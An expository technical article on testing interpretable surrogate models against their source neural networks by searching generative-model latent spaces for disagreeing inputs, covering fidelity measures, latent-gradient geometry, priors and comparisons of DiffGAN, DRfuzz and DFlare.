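# Searching generative-model latent spaces for inputs where a surrogate and its source network disagree

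## Interpretable surrogates, disagreement and generative models

A surrogate is a simple model trained to give the same outputs as a more complicated one, often a neural network (the source network) whose behavior people want to understand but cannot read off from its weights. The surrogate can be a decision tree, a short list of if-then rules or a linear formula with few terms, all of which a person can follow from input to output. If the surrogate behaves like the source network, conclusions about the surrogate's behavior also apply to the network. Testers can check whether the two behave alike by looking for counterexamples, which are inputs on which the models give different outputs. When the inputs are images, the candidates can come from a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new images resembling its training data.

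### Why people build surrogates

To build a surrogate, one runs the source network on a large set of inputs and fits a simpler model to its outputs, usually without using the true labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes this as choosing the surrogate g that minimizes L(g, f) + λR(g). The source network is f, L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, R increases with the complexity of g, and λ sets how much mismatch to accept in exchange for a simpler model. A user can then reason with g directly instead of querying the network case by case.

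The complexity term is there because a decision tree with ten thousand leaves might match the network very well but be too large for anyone to read. Some designs try to make readable surrogates more accurate. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) studied trees that split the inputs into regions by simple rules and then fit an additive model (a sum of separate effects, one per feature) inside each region.

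A surrogate can also be another neural network. In knowledge distillation, engineers train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", mostly to get a model small enough to run on a phone, though some researchers distill into simpler models to understand the teacher. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a "replacement model" of a language model by replacing part of the model's layers with units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to recognizable concepts. Their largest version for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token (word or piece of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher.

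### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match the source network's on a stated set of inputs. The usual set is held-out data, meaning examples that nobody used to fit the surrogate. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, used two measures for students and teachers. Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which both models rank the same label first:

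agreement = (number of inputs where top label of f = top label of g) / (number of inputs)

The other measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. It also captures differences in confidence when both models rank the same label first, such as when one gives "cat" 51% and the other gives it 99%.

Published figures vary a good deal with the pair of models and the data:

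- *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports 89% agreement on average between deep models and the decision trees distilled from them.
- In *ConceptDistil* (2022) the best plain surrogate reached 98.44% fidelity to a feed-forward network, and 93.31% to a classifier made of many decision trees.
- *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) scored decision trees against neural networks by F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall, with 1 as its maximum). The result was 0.997 on a dermatology dataset and 0.842 on a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 samples in all.

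A surrogate can fall short of 100% fidelity even when it is large enough to match its source network exactly. Stanton and colleagues showed this by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, which guaranteed that a perfect match existed. With a small network on handwritten digits, agreement passed 99%. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training data. Agreement on those training images was also incomplete, at 95%. They traced the failure to optimization, because training settles on a student that differs from the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports fidelity below 100% across several datasets. A readable surrogate usually can't represent the source network exactly, which adds another source of disagreement.

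A surrogate can also agree closely with its source network just because both are accurate. If two separately trained models are each correct on 99% of test images, they must agree on at least 98% of them. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with a control, a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. The control often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did. Without such a control, a fidelity figure may mostly reflect the accuracy of both models.

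### What a high average can hide

Suppose a surrogate agrees with an image classifier on 98% of 10,000 test images. The 200 disagreements might be scattered over every class, or they might all fall among 400 images of one rare kind. In the second case, the surrogate matches the network only half the time on that kind, so users should not rely on it there. The percentage is the same in both cases, but anyone with the test set can look for such clusters. The test set cannot be used to find disagreements on kinds of image it lacks. If all 10,000 photographs show daylight scenes, the 98% does not measure agreement on night scenes.

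Fidelity depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the two models being compared. In *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) define the discrepancy between a teacher and a student as the average gap between their outputs over inputs drawn from a distribution p, so changing p can change the discrepancy even when both models stay the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise treats explanations of networks as surrogates whose error depends on a chosen distribution of questions, only finitely many of which researchers can check.

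How often a simplified model agrees with its original can depend heavily on the inputs used to compare them, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, where the task is to predict the right closing bracket. They then simplified each model by reducing the vectors that steer its attention to a few dimensions, a common step when researchers want to see what a model has learned. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket patterns like those in training. On patterns absent from training, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Someone who had studied only the simplified version would have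 underrated the original. A different simplification, which made each attention step pick a single position, could have led them to overrate it, because that version did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

A tester who could prove that the two models agree on every possible input would not need to depend on the test set. This is feasible for some pairs. The combinatorial optimization survey describes an algorithm that compiles an ensemble of decision trees into a single tree that computes the same function. But even deciding whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. The survey also describes a weaker requirement, that the models agree only on plausible inputs, such as those close to the real data. Searching for counterexamples among realistic images applies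 the same restriction, but failing to find one does not prove that the models agree on all such images.

All of this concerns outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models can agree everywhere and still compute their answers differently, so a mechanism missing from the surrogate may still exist in the original. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as surrogates for closed ones, finds that matching predictions do not imply matching attributions (scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output).

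### Raw-input search

A test set may not include every input on which two models disagree, so testers also search for new ones. Software engineers call this differential testing. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) applies it to pairs of image classifiers and calls an input that separates the two models a triggering input. Standard attacks on a single model are a poor substitute for searching for disagreement directly. In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, cited in *DiffGAN*, only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images (images altered slightly to make one classifier err) drew different outputs from the two models under comparison.

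The direct method is raw-input search, which starts from an image, repeatedly changes its pixels, and keeps the changes that widen the gap between f(x) and g(x). Without other constraints on the pixels, this tends to produce an image that looks like static. A 28 × 28 grayscale image with 256 brightness levels per pixel can take about 10^1888 forms, and almost all of them look like noise. The surrogate was trained to match the source network only on a tiny, orderly subset of these, so the two can differ everywhere else. Large gaps are therefore easy to find outside that subset, and an optimizer that maximizes only the gap will move there.

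Fang and colleagues ran into a version of this when they trained a generator, without real data, to produce inputs on which a student and its teacher disagreed. The generator tended to produce what they call "abnormal" samples, on which the two models' predictions differed wildly, so they changed the objective to put less emphasis on very large differences. In the related task of finding a changed input that flips a single model's decision, *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (2023) notes that altering input features without proper regularization gives results resembling adversarial samples. One can forbid large changes, but then the search stays close to its starting images. Even small pixel changes sometimes produce invalid inputs, which people no longer recognize as belonging to the task.

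Some testers still want noise-like inputs, and they have a reasonable case. The outputs on static are real behavior of both models. A single image of static on which the models differ refutes the claim that the surrogate computes the same function as the source network, since that claim requires them to agree on every input. A deployed system may also receive strange inputs, from a broken camera or from someone trying to fool it.

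Most uses of a surrogate require it to match its source network only on ordinary inputs. A hospital that reads a decision tree to understand its scan classifier needs the two to agree on scans, and a disagreement on noise reveals very little about whether they do. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also warn that invalid inputs can distort an assessment of the models. Noise seems unhelpful for repairing a surrogate, too. When Stanton and colleagues added noise images to a student's training data, the student did worse than the baseline on every measure, including fidelity to the teacher. For a surrogate that people will consult about ordinary inputs, realistic counterexamples are therefore the ones to look for. Disagreements on noise matter mainly to those who expect attacks or claim full equivalence.

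### How generative models make images

Each generative model used for this purpose contains a trained generator that takes a list of numbers, called the latent vector, and returns an image. The latent space is the set of all such vectors. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares the three main kinds of generative model as tools for testing image classifiers.

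A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains two networks together, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that vector. Training penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt images. With that penalty alone, the latent space would have "holes", regions that decode into unrealistic images. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes this problem for ordinary autoencoders. A VAE makes the space smoother by adding some randomness during training and a second penalty that pushes the latent vectors toward a standard bell-shaped distribution. The decoder then serves as the generator, producing new images from latent vectors drawn from that distribution. It can also produce a variation on an existing image if the image's latent vector is changed slightly before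 decoding.

A basic generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random latent vectors into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real ones. The two networks train against each other, and only the generator is needed afterwards. GAN images are often more realistic than those of a VAE, but training is less stable, and a GAN can suffer mode collapse, producing only a limited variety of images.

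A diffusion model generates images from random noise, which serves as its latent vector. During training, developers add noise to real images step by step until nothing recognizable remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. Applying the network repeatedly to random noise then produces an image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, also takes a text prompt that guides each step. It works on a compressed representation, which a decoder turns into a full-size picture at the end.

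### Latent search

In latent search, the tester keeps the generator G fixed and varies the latent vector z. Each round, the tester generates the image G(z), runs both the source network and the surrogate on it, scores how far their outputs differ, and changes z to raise the score. Raw-input search uses the same loop but changes pixels directly. For a GAN, z is often only a hundred or so numbers long, while even a small 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 pixel values, and a slight change in z can alter the pose, style or color of the whole object. Every candidate is an image that the generator can produce, so the search avoids most images that look like static but also misses any real image that the generator cannot make.

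In a full test of a surrogate, the tester first decides whether to use a generator and, if so, which kind. The tester then chooses a disagreement score and a method for moving through the latent space, and runs the search. People or automatic checks remove the images that are not valid inputs. The tester then determines which of the remaining disagreements would also occur on real images and which depend on artifacts, which are features that come from the generator and not from the data it learned. The counterexamples that pass both checks are evidence about the surrogate, and the tester can use them to retrain it or to narrow the range of inputs on which others should trust it.

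## What changes when the search runs through a generator

Raw-input search and latent search maximize the same score over different variables. With f, g and G standing for the source network, the surrogate and the generator as before, let D measure how far apart two outputs are, for example the absolute difference between two numbers. Raw-input search solves

maximize D(f(x), g(x)) over inputs x

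and latent search solves

maximize D(f(G(z)), g(G(z))) over latent vectors z.

Every G(z) is itself a possible input x, so the maximum gap over z cannot exceed the maximum gap over x. Whether the gaps that latent search finds lie at realistic inputs depends on how well the generator's range (the set of all inputs it can produce) matches the real inputs, and on where in that range the search ends.

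### The latent gradient

If the outputs of both models change smoothly with the input, the gap between them, Δ(x) = D(f(x), g(x)), has a gradient ∇Δ. Each entry of ∇Δ is the rate at which the gap grows as one pixel gets brighter. Raw-input search adds a small multiple of ∇Δ to the image and repeats.

Latent search needs the same information for each latent number. A small change in the latent number z_j changes pixel i at the rate ∂G_i/∂z_j, and the change in pixel i alters the gap at the rate ∂Δ/∂x_i. By the chain rule, the total effect is the sum over all pixels:

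∂Δ/∂z_j = Σ_i (∂G_i/∂z_j) · (∂Δ/∂x_i)

The rates ∂G_i/∂z_j make up the Jacobian of G, a matrix J with one row per pixel and one column per latent number. The latent gradient is Jᵀ∇Δ, the transposed Jacobian times the input gradient.

Column j of J is the rate at which the image changes with z_j, and entry j of the latent gradient is the dot product of that column with ∇Δ. Any part of ∇Δ at right angles to all the columns therefore contributes nothing, and the generator cannot move the current image in those directions. With 100 latent numbers and 3,072 pixel values, the columns span at most 100 dimensions, so the search excludes at least 2,972 independent directions, however strongly the two models disagree along them.

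A latent step of size η moves the image, to a first approximation, by ηJJᵀ∇Δ, whereas a raw-input step would move it by η∇Δ. Gerken (2023) gives this formula in lecture slides on counterfactual explanations, which are changed inputs that flip a classifier's decision. If the columns of J were perpendicular and of length one, JJᵀ would only project the gradient onto the directions that the generator can produce. Real generators also rescale those directions. A direction in which the image changes ten times as fast per unit of z gets a hundred times the weight, so the search tends to follow the directions in which the image changes fastest, even where the models disagree more along others.

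For diffusion models, there is reason to expect the favored directions to be realistic. *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) optimizes the starting noise of diffusion models and related generators. It shows that in a perfectly trained model, the Jacobian repeatedly multiplies the gradient by covariance matrices of the data, which strengthens the directions in which real images vary most. One demonstration started from a generated picture of a bulbul, a kind of songbird, and optimized the noise to match most of the pixels of a different target image. The intermediate pictures showed other species of bulbul. The theory assumes zero training loss, which no real model reaches, but others have found the method useful. For example, *Dflow-SUR* (2025) applies it to aerodynamic design.

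Some generators can produce any input. A normalizing flow can, because it is an invertible network whose latent vector has as many entries as the input, and a diffusion model run without fresh randomness at each step behaves the same way. Ben-Hamu and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, every possible image, even static, has exactly one starting noise vector that leads to it. The Jacobian of such a generator shrinks the unrealistic directions but does not remove them. In slides from an earlier talk, Gerken (2023) states a theorem that, for a well-trained flow, the weight on these directions goes to zero as the data concentrate on an ever thinner surface. A similar theorem covers other generators if their range contains the data and anything else in it is improbable. In practice the shrinking is incomplete. *Principal Component Density Estimation for Scenario Generation Using Normalizing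 Flows* (2021) explains that a flow fitted to such data squeezes the latent space nearly flat, and that many latent vectors still correspond to no real data. A long enough search can reach these vectors.

The gradient argument also doesn't apply when the surrogate is a decision tree. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show where the output changes. Testers can instead use search methods that need no gradients, but these are still restricted to inputs in the generator's range.

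### A worked example

Suppose an input consists of three numbers and all real inputs lie on the plane x3 = 0. The source network computes f = x1 − x2, and the surrogate computes g = x1 − x2 + 5·x3. They agree exactly on every real input.

The difference g − f is 5·x3, and its gradient, (0, 0, 5), is perpendicular to the plane. A raw-input search that starts at a real input and takes one step of length 0.5 along this gradient reaches x3 = 0.5, where the gap is 2.5. No real input has x3 = 0.5.

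A term that is zero everywhere on the plane doesn't affect the surrogate's fit to data there, so training on those data gives no reason to remove it. The same holds in general. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier with bounded gradients, one can construct another that agrees with it everywhere on the data but has almost arbitrary gradients in directions leading away from the data. They were studying how a company could fake an explanation of its model. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants by gender, income and taxes paid, and taxes are always 0.4 times income. Adding 1000 × (0.4·income − taxes) to the score doesn't change it for any real applicant. But if a search raises taxes by 0.01 and leaves income alone, the added term shifts the score by 10, so a raw-input search comparing the two versions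 would report a large disagreement about an applicant who cannot exist.

Suppose the search now runs through the generator G(z) = (z1, z2, 0), which produces exactly the plane. The columns of its Jacobian, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are both perpendicular to (0, 0, 5), so the latent gradient is zero. The gap is also zero for every z, so latent search correctly finds no counterexample.

A trained generator will be slightly inaccurate. If it produces (z1, z2, 0.1·z1), a slightly tilted plane, the gap becomes 0.5·|z1|. If the tester caps the length of z at 2, the search ends at z = (2, 0) or (−2, 0), where the gap is 1.0. The generator's error causes this entire gap, because the nearest real input to the generated (2, 0, 0.2) is (2, 0, 0), where the models agree. Under random sampling, with z1 drawn from a standard normal distribution, |z1| averages about 0.80, so the gap averages only about 0.40,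 and fewer than 5% of draws reach 1.0. Optimization therefore amplifies the generator's error, since the score is highest where the generator is most wrong in a direction that affects the gap between the two models.

This error would also be hard to spot by looking at the input. The latent gradient is (0.5, 0), so each step moves the input in proportion to (0.5, 0, 0.05). Nearly all the visible change is ordinary variation in x1, but the gap comes entirely from the small drift in x3.

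Latent search can also miss a real disagreement if the generator cannot produce the inputs where it occurs. Suppose the source network stays the same, the surrogate becomes x1 + 2·x2, and the generator produces only (z1, 0, 0). At the real input (0, 1, 0), the source network outputs −1 and the surrogate outputs 2, a gap of 3. The generator never varies x2, so latent search finds that the gap and its latent gradient are zero everywhere. The search cannot distinguish this from the earlier case, in which the models agreed on all the data. More search steps or a better optimizer would not reveal the disagreement.

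The same inequality bounds the error in both examples. If the gap changes by at most K per unit of distance, then its values at two inputs a distance η apart differ by at most Kη. The tilted generator's output was 0.2 away from the nearest real input and K was 5, so the false gap could be at most 1.0. The real input (0, 1, 0) was at distance 1 from the second generator's nearest possible output and K was 3, so the missed gap could be at most 3. Both examples reach these limits exactly. For image classifiers K can be very large, since adversarial examples flip a decision with changes people barely notice. A generator whose images are off by a barely visible amount can therefore create a large false gap or hide a real one.

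### Why the search also needs a prior

The cap on the length of z did a good deal of work in the tilted example. Without it the gap grows forever, and z1 = 20 already gives a gap of 10. Learned generators have the same trouble in a less tidy form. GAN training usually draws latent vectors from the standard normal distribution, in which each entry is independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and VAE training pushes them toward the same one. Neither generator gets much practice on vectors far from that distribution, so nothing in training forces it to turn them into sensible images. Testers therefore add a preference for ordinary latent vectors, based on this distribution, which statisticians call the prior:

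maximize D(f(G(z)), g(G(z))) − λR(z)

Here R(z) is large for unusual vectors, and λ sets how heavily they count against a candidate.

*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how quickly latent vectors become unusual away from zero. With two latent numbers, the standard normal density is about 0.0585 at (1, 1) and 0.0000196 at (3, 3), some 3,000 times lower. Byun and colleagues searched a VAE's latent space for images that a single classifier got wrong, and added a term rewarding latent entries close to zero. Even so, human judges accepted as valid only 310 of the 1,000 misclassified images that the search found on MNIST (handwritten digits), compared with 663 of 1,000 found by random sampling. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the figures were 542 and 687. The search needed far fewer candidates on MNIST, 3,324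 compared with about 300,000 for random sampling, but it took longer overall because its score was slow to compute. Byun and colleagues concluded that random sampling worked better than the search with the score they had used.

Pulling z toward zero is a mistake in many dimensions, even though the standard normal density is highest there, because random vectors almost never fall near zero. The squared length of z is a sum of k squares, one per latent number, and each square averages 1, so the length is about √k. Its standard deviation stays near 0.7 however large k gets. With 100 latent numbers, nearly all random vectors have a length between 8 and 12, and with 3,072 the typical length is about 55. Vectors near zero are rare because the region around the center has so little volume compared with the shell at distance √k.

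The usual penalty, the negative log of the density, equals half the squared length plus a constant, so it pulls the search into this nearly empty center. Ben-Hamu and colleagues therefore use the distribution of the length r = ‖z‖ instead, whose density is proportional to r^(k−1)·e^(−r²/2) and peaks at √(k−1). The term that Byun and colleagues used is largest at zero, although their latent vectors for digits and clothing had 32 entries and so a typical length of about 5.7. This may do little harm if the decoder still turns vectors near the center into good images.

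A vector can also have the right length and still not resemble a standard normal draw. With k = 100, a vector with one entry of 10 and 99 zeros has exactly the typical length, but a standard normal draw would essentially never contain an entry that large. Limiting the size of each entry rules out this vector.

One could skip the latent vector and penalize images to which the generative model assigns low probability. Flows and some diffusion models allow this, because one can compute the density they assign to an image. Ben-Hamu and colleagues doubt that this density is a good guide. When they blacked out a square in the middle of a test photograph, their model assigned the damaged picture a higher density than the original.

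Another option is to search near the latent vectors of real images. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searched a VAE's latent space for disagreements between two classifiers of house-number photographs, a small custom network and the larger, standard VGG-19. Each search started around the latent vector of a real test image and preferred candidates near it. This makes strange latent vectors less likely, but the search covers only the neighborhoods of images the tester already has.

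### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Searching through a generator grew partly out of work on adversarial examples for single classifiers. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, just as the inputs in the worked example lay on a plane. One popular explanation of adversarial examples was that they lie off this manifold. If so, a classifier could be easy to fool in directions its training never constrained and still be reliable on realistic images.

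Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether ordinary adversarial attacks leave the data manifold. So that they would know the manifold, they generated their own images, using a differentiable program to shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. They then attacked classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each successful attack, they looked for the closest image the program could produce with the same letter and font. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbors and got a similar result.

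They also searched the manifold. They encoded each test image as a latent vector and changed each entry by up to 0.3 to make the classifier err. Where they had to learn the generator, they also kept each entry between −2 and 2. To keep the true label from changing, they trained a separate generator (a VAE-GAN) for each class. Adversarial examples existed on the manifold too, but they were significantly harder to find. The changes made sense to a viewer, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar.

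For testing surrogates, the most relevant result came when Stutz and colleagues varied the amount of training data between 250 and 40,000 images. Classifiers trained on more data made fewer test errors, and on-manifold attacks against them succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed, except against classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The researchers conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the kind of mistake a test set samples. They compared single classifiers with true labels, so applying this to disagreements between two models is an extrapolation. If it holds, latent search tests something close to ordinary fidelity, while raw-input search tests something largely separate. The evidence is also weaker where the generator is weaker. Test error and on-manifold attack success were less closely linked on Fashion-MNIST,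 and most on-manifold examples for photographs of faces did not look realistic.

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) had already searched a generator's range for pairs of latent vectors, z and z′, such that G(z) and G(z′) are nearly the same image but the same classifier gives them very different outputs. A surrogate test compares two models on one image instead, but the reason for using a generator is the same, because arbitrary pairs of pixel arrays are, in the paper's words, "mostly garbage".

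Jalal and colleagues used a version of this search to attack Defense-GAN, which replaces each incoming image with a close match from a GAN's range before classifying it. Defense-GAN's developers had reported 96% accuracy on attacked digits, and an earlier attack had lowered this to 55%. Jalal and colleagues lowered it to 3% while keeping every attacked image close to a real test digit. Restricting a classifier to generated images therefore does not remove its errors, so leaving the manifold is not their only cause.

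Jalal and colleagues' results on faces are harder to interpret. They ran the pair search on a classifier that labels photographs by gender, and 93% of the resulting pairs met the limit on how far apart the two images could be. Of those, 57% received different labels. But many of the images had features of both classes, and the classifier is not clearly wrong to change its label for a borderline face after a tiny adjustment. They also warn that nothing guarantees that either image in a pair is close to a real one.

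Training a digit classifier on a small number of pairs from the search raised its accuracy on attacked real test digits to 96.26%, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method tested. With too many pairs, the classifier could overfit to artifacts of the generator and guess at random on real digits. The tilted plane fails in the same way, since the search favors the generator's errors and training then fits the model to them as if they were properties of the data.

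Later work, including the proof by Anders and colleagues and the theorems in Gerken's slides, supports the basic geometry, but a search through an imperfect generator may still drift away from the data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues that plain gradient steps in a VAE's latent space can stray from the data because neither the classifier nor ordinary distance between latent vectors indicates where the data are. If the data form a ring, for instance, the straight route between two points on it may cross the hole. The paper proposes using the decoder to measure the length of each latent step, with steps through sparse regions counted as longer, so that the search goes around the hole.

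## Latent search compared with searching raw inputs

Latent search takes more preparation than raw-input search because the tester has to train or find a generator and check its images. It also misses disagreements on inputs the generator cannot produce. But in published comparisons on image classifiers, it found more counterexamples that pass as valid inputs, often several times as many in the same time. These comparisons are imperfect because the methods usually differ in more than the use of a generator. They support using a generator when the inputs are images, a good generator exists or is easy to train, and the test set contains few disagreements.

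### How DiffGAN works

DiffGAN, the most thoroughly tested of these methods, compares two image classifiers without access to their weights or gradients. Aghababaeyan and colleagues assume that the classifiers' training data are unavailable, so they train a GAN on the test images. They add rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred and brightness-adjusted copies of each image to make the GAN's training set more varied.

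The search uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and altering the better ones. It starts with 100 random latent vectors of 100 numbers each. In every round, the generator turns the vectors into images, both classifiers label them, and the program saves any image that gets two different labels. Two scores determine which vectors survive:

- Divergence is the distance between the two models' lists of class probabilities, plus 1 if their top labels differ.
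- Diversity is the distance between the new image and the most similar of the images that represent the counterexamples found so far.

The algorithm doesn't add these scores together. It keeps vectors that offer different trade-offs between them.

The researchers tested what each score contributes by running the search with one score at a time on two pairs of classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. For the first pair, the full method found 80,700 counterexamples and scored 2,397 on a measure of variety based on the volume the images' features span. With only the divergence score, the search found 109,146 counterexamples, but many were near-copies of each other, and the variety measure fell to 739. With only the diversity score, the measure rose to 2,656, but the search found only 14,538 counterexamples. The second pair showed the same pattern.

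After the search, two filters remove images that are probably invalid. The GAN's discriminator rejects those it classifies as unrealistic, and a second filter rejects any image whose structural similarity to the closest real image is below 40%. The researchers chose this threshold after labeling 1,000 generated images by hand for each dataset. They acknowledge that the threshold may remove some valid images. These would be images unlike any the tester already has, and producing such images is part of the reason for using a generator.

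### Results against DRfuzz

The comparison method, DRfuzz, starts from real images and alters them with mutation rules, favoring the rules that have worked best so far. It originally searched for images that an old version of a model gets right and an updated version gets wrong. Aghababaeyan and colleagues changed it to keep every image on which the two models disagree. They ran both methods for one, two and three hours, three times each, on four pairs of MNIST classifiers and four of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The models in each pair differed mainly in one respect, and their test accuracies were at most 3.68 percentage points apart.

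The table shows averages over the three runs. The third column gives the number of disagreements among the 10,000 real test images, and the last two columns give the ratio of DiffGAN's count to DRfuzz's.

| Dataset | Main difference within the pair | Test-set disagreements | DRfuzz, 1 hour | DiffGAN, 1 hour | Ratio, 1 hour | Ratio, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Architecture | 82 | 1,231 | 5,028 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
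| MNIST | Training data | 95 | 1,529 | 4,340 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | Optimizer | 268 | 3,355 | 7,397 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | Training settings | 112 | 1,180 | 5,643 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Architecture | 1,993 | 34,510 | 80,842 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Training data | 618 | 7,052 | 62,353 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimizer | 959 | 9,670 | 66,080 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Training settings | 1,750 | 23,523 | 74,530 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

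DiffGAN found more counterexamples than DRfuzz in every setting, about four times as many on average. Its lead shrank with time on MNIST, but not consistently on CIFAR-10. For the MNIST pair with different training data, DRfuzz found counterexamples at a roughly constant rate, while DiffGAN found 61% of its three-hour total in the first hour. If both methods kept up their third-hour rates, DRfuzz would catch up on that pair after another four or five hours.

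The test-set column shows that the CIFAR-10 classifiers with different architectures disagree on almost 2,000 real test images, which a tester could study without a generator. On CIFAR-10, DiffGAN's lead was largest for the two pairs with the fewest test-set disagreements. The MNIST pairs don't follow this pattern, and eight pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, a generator is most useful when the test set contains only a few dozen disagreements.

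DiffGAN's images were also valid more often. Three judges looked at samples of 364 to 384 images per method and pair from the two-hour runs, and an image counted as valid if at least two of them accepted it. On MNIST, the valid share was between 80% and 91% for DiffGAN and between 75% and 82% for DRfuzz. For the MNIST pair with different training data, the shares were 80% for DiffGAN and 79% for DRfuzz, which is no real difference in samples of this size. On the two CIFAR-10 pairs that the judges examined, the shares were 78% and 71% for DiffGAN, compared with 67% and 58% for DRfuzz.

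A labeling company that handled other MNIST samples was much more lenient. Of 1,200 images per method and pair, it marked 3 to 34 of DiffGAN's and 21 to 121 of DRfuzz's as invalid. DiffGAN still did better, but its invalid share was below 3% instead of 9% to 20%. Validity figures therefore depend heavily on who judges the images. The paper also converts the three judges' percentages into estimated numbers of valid images, but the percentages are safer to use because some of the estimates don't fit the paper's other figures. For the first MNIST pair, the estimate is 8,292 valid images per two-hour run, although the runs averaged only about 7,500 images in total.

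The number of counterexamples can also mislead, because we learn little more about a surrogate from a thousand versions of one odd-looking 4 than from one. The researchers therefore compared the variety in samples of 1,000 images from each method. DiffGAN scored higher for every pair and time budget, though sometimes only slightly. For the MNIST pair with different training data, for example, it scored 662 with a three-hour budget, and the other method scored 646.

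They also tested whether the counterexamples show where each model is reliable. For each MNIST pair, they trained a selector to predict which of the two classifiers would label a given image correctly. Selectors trained on 700 of DiffGAN's counterexamples were right 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for those trained on 700 of DRfuzz's. Half the test images came from each method. Always choosing the model in each pair that was right more often would have scored roughly 66% to 75%, if the test images had the same mix as the labeled samples. Selectors trained on DRfuzz's counterexamples did little better than that. All the test images were artificial, however, so the selectors might do worse on real ones.

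### What the comparison leaves open

DRfuzz mutates an input and checks the result, without using pixel gradients. DiffGAN's advantage over DRfuzz is therefore weak evidence about how it would compare with gradient-based search on raw inputs. Gradient-based search might find counterexamples much faster, though perhaps less realistic ones.

The validity results also combine the effects of the generator and the filters. DRfuzz uses a GAN's discriminator to reject invalid images but has no similarity filter. Aghababaeyan and colleagues attribute part of DiffGAN's higher validity to its additional filtering.

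The experiments also don't include a run that draws random latent vectors without searching, which would show how much of the result comes from the generator alone. The diversity-only runs come closest, and they found less than a fifth as many counterexamples as the full method, so the divergence score seems to account for much of the full method's success. A random baseline would have been useful because random sampling gave Byun and colleagues a higher share of valid images than their search did.

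The researchers do not say whether the time budget includes training the GAN. Presumably it does not, because the search starts with a trained GAN and they report training time separately. Training took between 371 and 607 seconds on sets of 60,000 to 100,000 digits, so including one training run would leave DiffGAN ahead on all the MNIST pairs. But choosing good settings meant training many GANs and comparing their images with real ones, and the researchers do not report the total time for this. The time spent preparing a GAN matters less when a tester compares many models, because one GAN can be used for every pair that classifies the same kind of image. DRfuzz also requires some training time, because it needs a trained discriminator.

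### Searching pixels for disagreement

DFlare, another method that searches raw inputs, finds counterexamples so quickly that the number a generator finds is a weak reason to use one. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used DFlare in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* to compare image classifiers with their compressed versions. Their 21 pairs included models compressed by removing weights, storing weights with fewer bits, or knowledge distillation. DFlare applies one mutation at a time to a real image. Its score is higher when the gap between the two models' outputs is larger and when the outputs are new.

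DFlare found a counterexample from every starting image, taking 0.52 seconds and about 25 queries on average. An earlier tool, DiffChaser, needed more than 52 seconds and about 3,640 queries, and on ImageNet it succeeded for around 20% of starting images. Tian and colleagues attribute some of DiffChaser's failures to its score, which measures how uncertain either model is but ignores the difference between the two models.

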